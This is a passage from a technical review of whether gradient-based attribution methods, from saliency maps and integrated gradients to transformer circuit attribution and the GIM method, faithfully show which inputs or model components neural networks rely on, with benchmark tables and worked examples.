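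*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising because a linear explanation obviously can't capture a model with many linear pieces. This seems to miss the point, since model B has only two pieces. The theorem holds because a total change from a distant baseline contains no information about the slope at the input. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes crediting groups of features instead.

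People do use attributions to predict the effect of small changes, though it is fair to say in defence of integrated gradients that they were never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a treatment's measured benefit.

The theorem doesn't apply to raw gradients because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can be used to tell whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, while complete and linear methods can fail even then. Their result uses a single size of change for a whole class of models, but the size has to depend on the model. For example, 100(x − 1)² has a gradient of zero at x = 1, as a constant function does, but it rises by 1 when x moves by 0.1.

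The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight data sets, training ten networks on each and choosing 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the attributions could predict which direction raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing. On simple tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better.

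On images, every method, including the gradient, was close to random guessing. For a pixel whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, 10% of the range is 0.1, which is more than ten times the typical distance to the nearest boundary between linear regions in the small networks that Hanin and Rolnick measured. The gradient may therefore not have applied over most of the change.

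## Do large gradients mark the features a network uses?

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether gradients predict the effect of changing one feature. People who look at saliency maps usually assume something looser, that pixels with large gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with small ones. Even this is hard to test, because there is usually nothing to compare the map with. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we knew which features were important to a network, we wouldn't need to estimate their importance.

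Removing the highlighted pixels to see whether the network does worse may produce photographs unlike anything in the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned about their own 2016 test. Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters for a ResNet-50 that classifies 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Missing information can therefore explain only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and most of the rest must come from testing it on images unlike those it was trained on.

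### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues avoid both problems by testing a weaker condition, that a map depends on what the network has learned. Maps that fail this condition can't help to debug the network. In one test, they replace the trained weights with random ones and recompute the map, randomizing the whole network at once, a growing number of layers, or one layer at a time. In another, they compare the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. If the maps barely change in these tests, they can't reveal much about what the network learned.

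In a linear model, the raw gradient passes the weight test automatically, because the gradient is the list of coefficients. The raw gradient also passed both tests in deep networks. Guided backpropagation, which sharpens its maps by discarding negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, did not pass them. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps were independent of the network's weights and training data. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) also lists gradient times input and integrated gradients among the methods that failed on images.

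*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) revised some of these findings by showing that the results of the weight tests depend on the images. It uses pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. For example, one network learns to recognise the shape in a picture and another the digit. On such tasks, both raw gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. The paper concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

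The case against methods that multiply by the input is also weaker than it looks. Gradient times input gives a pixel with value zero a score of zero in every network, just as coefficient times value does in every linear model, so the maps of two unrelated networks will be zero at the same pixels. If the gradients of the two networks have unrelated signs, their signed scores will be nearly uncorrelated, but the absolute values can still be similar because both sets of gradients are multiplied by the same image.

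*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) applies a version of the weight test to ImageNet classifiers. The average rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.075 for raw gradients and 0.016 for integrated gradients, where zero means the rankings are unrelated. In this test, integrated gradients depended on the weights at least as much as raw gradients did.

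Passing the tests is only weak evidence that a ranking is correct. A method that ranked features from the smallest gradient to the largest would pass whenever the usual gradient ranking passes, because the two rankings always change together. But if either ranking is correct, the other puts the features in exactly the wrong order.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Many researchers still evaluate rankings by removing pixels without retraining the network. A deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as someone removes pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good ranking should make the first curve fall quickly and the second rise quickly, so Møller and colleagues subtract the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. They compared nine methods on 1,000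 ImageNet photographs, using three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. These are four of the average scores:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.294 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 |
| RISE (measures the effect of covering random parts of the image) | 0.422 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |

The raw gradient had the lowest score of the nine methods. Møller and colleagues propose Ra-NEM and train it to do well on these same curves, so its high score is not independent evidence that it explains the networks better. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so we can't tell from it whether raw gradients beat chance.

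Møller and colleagues want to optimise these curves rather than replace them, but they acknowledge that the results depend on how one removes pixels. On one network, integrated gradients scored 0.138 when the missing pixels were replaced with random noise, 0.160 with a blurred image and 0.191 with zeros. The three attribution methods tested kept the same order, but raw gradients weren't among them.

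There may also be no single ranking that is right however many features are kept. Such a ranking requires the best set of n features to be part of the best set of n + 1, a condition that Møller and colleagues call monotonicity and consider unrealistic for many models. Take the function max(0.6c, a × b) at a = b = c = 1, with missing features set to zero. The best single feature to keep is c, which gives an output of 0.6, but the best pair is a and b, which gives 1. No ranking can be right for both sizes. This can't happen in a linear model, where the best set always consists of the features with the largest contributions.

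### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues deal with the problem of unfamiliar images by training new networks on the altered data, a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and train a ResNet-50 from scratch on the result. They train five networks for each ranking method and each fraction of pixels removed. If the ranking identified the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

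They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used a linear model and the worst possible ranking of the features. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

The table shows accuracy on two sets of photographs, one of birds and one of food, after the removal of 90% of the pixels. Lower numbers indicate a better ranking:

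| Pixels ranked by | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing removed) | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random order | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Raw gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradients reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. The gradient was also worse at finding important pixels than an edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all. SmoothGrad did worse still, and the new networks lost almost no accuracy when the pixels it ranked highest were removed. Results on ImageNet were similar, with accuracy of 63.53% after random removal and 66.75% after removal by raw gradient.

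Gradients did worse than random when Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, which put pixels with large negative gradients near the bottom. Saliency maps normally use the gradient's magnitude. When they ranked pixels by magnitude, by squaring the gradients, the result was slightly better than random. This suggests that ordinary saliency maps did about as well as chance, rather than worse.

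### Why do the squared averages do so well?

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, while VarGrad computes the gradients' variance. The two are closely related, because

average of squares = (average)² + variance

Hooker and colleagues observe that for many images the average gradient seems small compared with its fluctuations. Both methods then mostly measure how much the gradient varies around the input, which is very different from what a coefficient measures. In the earlier function, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) + 2b, with enough noise to average over the wave, the mean slope for x is about 1, but the mean squared slope is about 51. For b, the mean squared slope is 4. SmoothGrad-Squared would therefore rank x well above b, although a unit change in b has about twice the effect.

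Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why such a measure works so well on photographs, but noticed that it tends to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered across the image. This may account for much of the difference. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so a new network can learn a lot from the remaining 10% of pixels if they are spread out, but much less about an object that has been removed.

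Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this suspicion by processing maps without using the network or the data. Such processing can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They attribute the effect to a bias toward blurry maps, which they found on three image data sets and also in ROAD, a later variant of the test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this with a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which smoothing one method's maps raised that method's performance to the level of the best methods.

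In the same paper, accuracy under integrated gradients also didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed, so the method's poor ROAR results aren't unique to Hooker and colleagues' experiments. But it no longer seems safe to treat a high ROAR score, such as SmoothGrad-Squared's, as proof that a map describes the network accurately.

Replacing the removed pixels with one fixed value can also cause problems, according to several studies cited in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024). For example, a new network may be able to detect where the pixels were removed and use the shape of the gap to help predict the class.

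### Does retraining test the network or the data?

ROAR tests new networks rather than the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, argues that ROAR therefore mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set.

For example, suppose a network receives readings from the two thermometers that always agree, but uses only thermometer a. Its gradient is (1, 0), which correctly shows that it ignores b. If we remove a and retrain, the new network will use b instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count a as unimportant, even though the original network used nothing else.

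Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundancy can hide a feature's importance, so they recommend removing features in several stages, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy is gone. This would show that a and b contain the same information, but not which of them the original network used. When accuracy does fall, they argue, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. That inference is more reliable than concluding that pixels were uninformative because accuracy did not fall, but it still assumes that the original and retrained networks learned similar things.

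### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

Shah and colleagues point out that ROAR considers only the top of a ranking. If large gradients mark the important features, then the pixels with the largest gradients should be more useful than those with the smallest. Their test, DiffROAR, compares the two directly. They train one set of new networks on images that contain only the top k% of pixels, and another on images that contain only the bottom k%, with zeros everywhere else:

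DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that pixels with small gradients were more useful. Shah and colleagues rank pixels by the magnitude of the gradient of the predicted class's logit, so the question about signs in ROAR doesn't arise. They tried values of k from 5% to 100% and averaged five runs for each:

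| Network and data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, house numbers (SVHN) | positive | positive, and much higher |
| Small fully connected network, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | about zero | positive |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | negative for k below 40% | positive |
| ResNet-18, ten groups of ImageNet classes | negative for k below 40% | positive |

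The gradients of the two standard ResNets ranked the pixels worse than chance. The results for three other convolutional networks were milder. With 20% of the pixels, DenseNet-121 scored about −5 percentage points, Inception-v3 about 2 and VGG-11 about 1, compared with roughly 15 after adversarial training. These results suggest that in standard convolutional networks, large gradients are a poor guide to which pixels are useful, and sometimes mark the less useful ones.

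The ambiguity of softmax logits can't explain the negative scores. Shah and colleagues repeated the test on the two ResNets with gradients of the training loss, which depends only on the probabilities, and the scores were again negative for k below 30%. Replacing pixels with random noise instead of zeros gave the same results on CIFAR-10, so the choice of zeros doesn't seem to matter much. The role of the sign is less clear. For a standard ResNet-18, ranking by a signed version of the gradient worked better than ranking by magnitude when k was below 50%, but Hooker and colleagues found that ignoring the sign helped.

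Adversarial training improved the scores in every case, and stronger adversarial training improved them further. This fits the earlier explanation that such training shrinks the parts of the gradient that don't help on real data. But it doesn't fix the gradients of an ordinary network. It produces a different model, with lower accuracy on unaltered images, and that model's map may not explain the network someone actually uses.

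Like ROAR, DiffROAR relies on new networks learning the same features as the original, a weakness that Shah and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-thermometer example, its score is zero because either reading alone is enough, even though the gradient of (1, 0) is perfectly accurate. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. To get around this, researchers have built data sets and networks where they know in advance which features matter.

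### Images with an empty block

Shah and colleagues built a data set called BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other always contains a square with lines through it, which is unrelated to the label. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the other half.

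A fully connected network and a ResNet-18 both classified 99.99% of new images correctly. Setting every pixel in the uninformative block to zero almost never changed their predictions, yet their gradients highlighted that block as well as the digit. After adversarial training, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

In a second version of the data, the digit is always at the top, and the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the digit but not the other block. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They also tested whether the unwanted gradients were left over from the random initial weights, but found that the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

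A simpler data set shows how leakage can arise. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the label, and the other nine are zero. The linear function

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every input correctly. If x₃ = 1, the gradient is still 1 for all of the first five features, including the four that are zero. Shah and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, one of the solutions that training can converge to has gradients with this pattern. A network with 10,000 hidden units that they trained on these data behaved the same way.

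In this example, the gradient behaves exactly like a coefficient, since changing x₁ from 0 to 1 would raise the score by 1. It is a mistake to read that coefficient as a contribution. Gradient times input would correct the mistake by giving 1 to x₃ and 0 to everything else. Shah and colleagues agree that gradients naturally reflect such hypothetical changes, but warn that this misleads people who want to know which part of a particular image mattered.

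Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't always help, though, because the uninformative block in BlockMNIST isn't blank. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation all highlighted it too. So did occlusion, which covers small patches and measures how the output changes. The occlusion result suggests that the networks' scores depended on the block to some extent, even if their decisions didn't. A network doesn't necessarily ignore a block that contains no information about the label, so BlockMNIST is an imperfect test of whether these methods identify the features a network uses.

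Adversarial training can remove the leakage in the simplified data by making small inputs ineffective. Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.35. The linear function's score for x₃ = 1 can then fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong label. Now take a function that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 and counts only the amount by which a value falls outside that range. Its score for x₃ = 1 is 0.65, which the attacker can reduce to 0.30 but can't make negative. Its gradient there is 1 for x₃ and zero for the other features. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the gradients of a network trained to resist changes of this size highlighted only the feature that carried the label.

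### Networks with known rules

Researchers can be certain what a network uses if they set its weights by hand, as Hao did for small LSTMs. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 chemistry graph networks, which pass information between the atoms of a molecule along its bonds. Each network detects one group of atoms, such as a carbon with exactly one hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. Whenever a network finds its group, the atoms in that group are the correct explanation of its output.

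Matuszek and colleagues gave each network two alternative final steps. Let p be a number computed for each atom, which is zero unless the atom completes the group. The simpler version outputs the largest p in the molecule. The other combines the atoms so that the output is always 0 or 1, and for a molecule with a single atom to check it reduces to

1 − ReLU(1 − p)

Both versions make the same decisions. The table shows how well each method separates the atoms in the group from the others. A score of 1 means that every atom in the group ranks above every other atom, and 0.5 is no better than chance:

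| Method | Largest p | Output of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

With the simpler version, raw gradients are almost perfect. Their main fault appears when a molecule contains the group twice, because the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy. The other version has the same formula as the saturation example of Sundararajan and colleagues, and its gradient is zero for every atom. Integrated gradients, computed along the line from an empty molecule to the real one, recover the answer.

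Even so, integrated gradients ranked some atoms wrongly in about 15% of the molecules for one group. Matuszek and colleagues also built a second network for the carbon–oxygen group that passes redundant information between neighbouring atoms before producing its output. Integrated gradients were perfect for every molecule they evaluated with the original network, but for only 7.6% with the new one. The two networks give the same answers for real molecules but different answers for the partly faded ones along the line, so their attributions can differ.

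These hand-built networks can prove that a failure is possible and show what causes it, but they can't show how often it happens in trained networks. Matuszek and colleagues also warn against using their results to declare one method better than another. The two versions of the final step show why, since someone who saw only the decisions could not tell whether the raw gradient would identify the right atoms almost perfectly or not at all.

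## Do input gradients fail in language models too?

Most of the evidence so far concerns images, where a feature is a pixel's brightness, which can change gradually. The text examples came from LSTMs, including the one that gave "more" a slightly negative gradient although the word was the obvious clue. Today's language models are transformers, and their features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The smallest real change to a text is to delete, insert or swap a whole token, so a token can't change gradually as brightness can.

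### One number per token

A language model looks up an embedding for each token, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient has an entry for every one of them. To get one number per token, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, choose a reference embedding and compute

token score = (embedding − reference embedding) · gradient

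This score is gradient times input, summed over the coordinates of the embedding, with the whitespace token's embedding as the baseline. If the output were a linear function of the embeddings, the score would equal the drop in the output when whitespace replaces the token.

Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1), the reference is (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient is (1, 3). The score is 1.5 × 1 − 1.5 × 3 = −3, so the token seems to count against the output. With a different reference token at (1, −1), the score is 1, and the same token seems to count in favour. The gradient is the same in both cases, so we can't interpret it as a word's effect without specifying which word would have been there instead.

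The score also extrapolates from small changes in an embedding to whole token swaps. The gradient is accurate for small changes, but these don't correspond to any edit of the text, since no token has the embedding (1.99, −1). How well the gradient predicts a real swap depends on how the network's output changes between the two embeddings.

### When attention scores compensate for each other

Transformers move information between tokens through attention. An attention head computes a score for each position it can read from, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the positions' value vectors, which hold the information to be copied.

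Edin and colleagues give an example with three positions, weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing a score means that its position gets no weight, and the softmax shares out the freed weight among the rest:

| Scores removed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| first | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| second | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| first and second | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

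Removing either score alone does nothing, because the other position supplies the same value. The two positions are redundant, like the two features in min(1, x₁ + x₂). Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

The gradient misses the two scores as well. Let aⱼ be the score of position j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the slope of the model's output z with respect to that weight. Raising aⱼ increases sⱼ at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and reduces every other weight sₖ at the rate sₖsⱼ. By the chain rule,

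∂z/∂aⱼ = gⱼsⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σ gₖsₖsⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other positions k. The weights add up to 1, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Raising the score for position j takes weight away from the other positions, which changes the output only to the extent that those positions contribute something different from position j. In the example, the second position contributes the same as the first, so its term is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The third contributes something different but already has zero weight, so its term is 0 × (1 − 0) = 0. The gradient with respect to the first score is therefore zero.

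A real softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is 0.997. Removing one of the high scores lowers the output to 0.993, and removing both lowers it to 0. The output's gradient with respect to each high score is about 0.0017.

The formula also covers ordinary saturation. If two positions have weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and values of 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is 0.99 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01. But removing that score would lower the output from 0.99 to 0.

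None of this affects the gradient with respect to the values. A small change in the value at the first position changes the output by half as much, and the gradient correctly reflects this. But the gradient can misrepresent the importance of tokens that affect the output by changing where the model attends, such as a word in a question that determines which sentence of a document the model reads from.

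To recover these tokens, Edin and colleagues change the backward pass but not the model's predictions. They divide the scores by a "temperature" of 2 before computing the softmax's slopes, which spreads the weights more evenly. In the example with scores of 5, 5 and 0, the third position's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039, so its different value counts about twelve times as much in the sum. The resulting gradient is still below 0.02, so the change makes the scores visible but does not measure the joint effect exactly.

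### How common is the redundancy?

Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They found it in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and data set. They looked only at attention patterns containing at least one of the most influential 1% of weights. They counted a pattern as self-repair if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the slopes gⱼ of those positions were nearly equal (a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean).

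According to the paper, these thresholds serve only to select cases to plot. The counts are also hard to interpret, because every layer has many heads and each head produces a pattern for every token, so 1,200 could be a small share of the total. Meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee a small gradient either. In a long text, a thousand positions with weights of 0.0005 together make up half of the attention, and if their values differ from those of the redundant positions, the sum in the formula can be large.

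The plots for Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, a data set of claims to check against a document, are better evidence. Removing the two largest scores together consistently changed the output more than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. The modified gradient also matched the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. This comparison covers only patterns that already met the criterion, but it shows that the redundancy occurs in trained models.

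### Products and normalisation

Before the softmax, each attention score is the product of a "query" from the position that attends and a "key" from the position it attends to. Both can depend on the same earlier quantity, X. For example, if X = 3, the query is 4X = 12, and the key is 5X = 15, then the score is 12 × 15 = 180, and replacing X with zero lowers it by 180. By the product rule, the gradient with respect to X is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120. Multiplying this by X gives 360, twice the true change.

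Half of the 360 is the effect of X through the query with the key held at 15, and the other half is its effect through the key with the query held at 12. Each half is the full 180 because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. The gradient is accurate for tiny changes: if X rises to 3.01, the score rises to 181.202, and the gradient predicts 181.2. Integrated gradients give the correct 180 because the average slope between 0 and 3 is 60, and 60 × 3 = 180.

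Edin and colleagues correct the double counting by halving the gradient at three kinds of product: query times key, attention weight times value, and the gating step in a transformer's feed-forward layers. Halving is correct when both factors depend fully on the quantity being measured. If one component supplied only the query and another only the key, removing the query component would lower the score by 180. Its ordinary gradient times value gives that figure, but the halved gradient gives only 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse in such cases.

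Layer normalisation causes a different error. At each position, a transformer adds up the outputs of many components and then rescales the total to a standard size. If one component's output shrinks, the rescaling amplifies the others.

Here is a simplified version that leaves out the subtraction of the mean. The total is (3, 4), where component A supplies the 3 and component B the 4. Normalisation divides by the length of the vector, which is 5, and the output is the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. The table compares each component's effect (the output with it minus the output without it) with two estimates:

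| Component | Actual effect | Gradient times value | Same, with the divisor fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.384 | 0 |

The ordinary estimates add up to zero because scaling both components by the same factor leaves the normalised output unchanged. The slope in that direction is therefore zero, and that slope is the sum of gradient times value. With a baseline of zero, the gradient-times-input estimates for a normalised layer, taken together, can't account for any of its output.

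Edin and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, which gives the right answer for A. But it gives B no credit, although removing B would raise the output from 0.6 to 1. The correction is therefore appropriate only if people want to know what a component contributes directly, without its effect on the scale of everything else.

### Seven models, one test

Edin and colleagues combine the three changes into a method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). To test its token rankings, they replace more and more of the text with whitespace, starting with the highest-ranked tokens. They then average the drop in the output as a fraction of its original value. This average is called comprehensiveness, and it should be high for a good ranking. They also repeat the test starting with the lowest-ranked tokens, where a good ranking should give a small drop.

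These are the results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. In each pair, the first number is the drop when the highest-ranked tokens go first, and the second is the drop when the lowest-ranked go first:

| Model | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.09 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.11 | 0.59 / 0.03 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.00 / 0.43 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.43 / 0.04 |
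| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.20 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.72 / 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.39 / 0.67 | 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.27 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.23 |

On Gemma-2 9B, comprehensiveness is 0.00 for gradient times input, 0.20 for integrated gradients and 0.43 for GIM. But integrated gradients aren't reliably better than gradient times input. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, integrated gradients score 0.00 and gradient times input scores 0.27. Integrated gradients also do worse on the larger Qwen model.

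For gradient times input, the drop is larger from the bottom of the ranking than from the top in five of the seven models, so the tokens it ranks lowest matter more than the ones it ranks highest. A random ranking would produce the same drop on average from either end. Reversing the ranking would swap the two numbers. On Gemma-2 9B, that would give 0.43 and 0.00, which is as good as GIM, and roughly the same holds for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-3.1 8B.

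So in these models the gradient scores contain a lot of information about which tokens matter, but often with the wrong sign. This doesn't help someone who has only the scores, because on Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 3B the original order works better than the reversed one, and nothing in the scores indicates which order to use.

To see which correction matters most, Edin and colleagues removed them from GIM one at a time. These are the comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ for the five models they used:

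| Version | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Without fixed normalisation | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Without halving at products | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Without the softmax correction | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The softmax correction addresses redundant attention, the paper's main discovery, but it makes the least difference. Removing it lowers the score by at most 0.06, and raises it on two models. On the other data sets, too, removing it usually does the least harm. Halving at products matters far more. On Gemma-2 2B, adding it alone to gradient times input raises comprehensiveness from 0.09 to 0.44. Redundant attention may be widespread in these models, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason their gradients rank tokens badly.

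This would also explain why GIM has little advantage over AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers that divides credit between multiplied terms in a similar way. On BoolQ, GIM scores slightly higher than AttnLRP on three of the five models on which the two can be compared, and slightly lower on the other two.

The test has the same weakness as other deletion tests, because text that is mostly whitespace is unlike what the models usually read. It also covers only open models, since computing gradients requires access to a model's weights. These models all date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters.

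### Ranking the parts of a model

Researchers use the same approximation inside language models. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and whose edges carry one node's output to another. A circuit is a subset of this graph responsible for some behavior. In a common test case, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

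The direct way to measure an edge's importance is to replace what it carries with what it carries for a different prompt, and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the changes from one backward pass:

importance = (sender's output for this prompt − its output for the other prompt) · gradient at the receiving node

According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), attribution patching is gradient times input, which researchers rediscovered under a new name. It should therefore have the same faults.

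The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests such rankings by keeping only the top-ranked edges and giving all the others their values for the alternative prompt. It measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one survives, with 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the whole model, and averages this over circuits of different sizes. Here are some of the scores that Edin and colleagues report:

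| Edges ranked by | Average of all tasks | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gradient | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Actual replacement, one edge at a time | not available | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

On average, the gradient ranking is much better than a random one, but integrated gradients and GIM are better still. The reason seems to differ between tasks. On the name task in GPT-2, actually replacing each edge (last row) scores 2.30, while the gradient estimate scores only 1.20, so the problem is the approximation. On multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, both score 0.85 and GIM scores 2.47, which suggests that the problem there is changing one edge at a time.

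A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out edges that push towards the wrong answer, because it then favors the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. GIM's 2.13 therefore means that its circuits leave out such edges, not that they reproduce the model well. Those edges are part of the explanation when a model barely gets an answer right.

The benchmark's other metric ignores the signs of the importance scores and measures how much the circuits' behavior differs from the whole model's. Lower scores are better, and random rankings score around 0.7. GIM and integrated gradients both score 0.07, and the plain gradient scores 0.08. Edin and colleagues consider this metric flawed because a method that correctly identifies opposing edges gets a worse score for including them. They suggest that GIM may lead on the main metric because it distinguishes positive from negative contributions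 more reliably. This is consistent with the reversed token rankings on BoolQ. In both tests, plain gradients are much better at identifying which parts matter than at identifying the sign of their effect.

### Learning the ranking instead

Arora and colleagues rank components by training an adjustable score for each one. At every training step, their method picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k components with the highest scores, and moves the others towards their values for the alternative prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. The method still relies on gradients, but it computes them while many components are changed at once.

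On the benchmark's official leaderboard, this method scores 5.6 for edges, and the runner-up scores 1.95. We can't compare 5.6 directly with GIM's 2.13, because the leaderboard uses a secret test set and Edin and colleagues used the public one. The learned ranking also takes 5,000 training steps for edges, which maximise the same difference between right and wrong answers that the benchmark measures. The gradient methods in the paper's comparison differentiate that quantity but don't adjust the ranking to increase it. In a comparison on the public test set that ranked whole components instead of edges, the learned ranking was significantly better than all the other methods, including GIM.

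Arora and colleagues also criticise the metric on which they lead. The score has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others, and large circuits dominate the average. They add a metric that rewards small circuits if they still give the right answer. On this metric, their standard method is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component ranked. So when the goal is a small circuit that works, training helps much less than the gap between 5.6 and 1.95 suggests.

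The rankings from the poorly performing gradient methods differed from the learned ranking on feed-forward blocks, but not on attention heads. This suggests that the gradient goes wrong in the feed-forward blocks, and is further evidence that redundancy in attention isn't the main problem.

### One change or several?

GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together. Edin and colleagues say that whether this is desirable depends on the causal question.

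Suppose a document states the same date in two sentences, and a model answers a question with that date. Cutting either sentence alone would not change the answer, and the ordinary gradient of the attention scores is a reasonable measure of the effect of cutting one sentence. To find out whether the date came from the document or from the model's training, we need the joint effect of cutting both sentences, which GIM comes closer to measuring.

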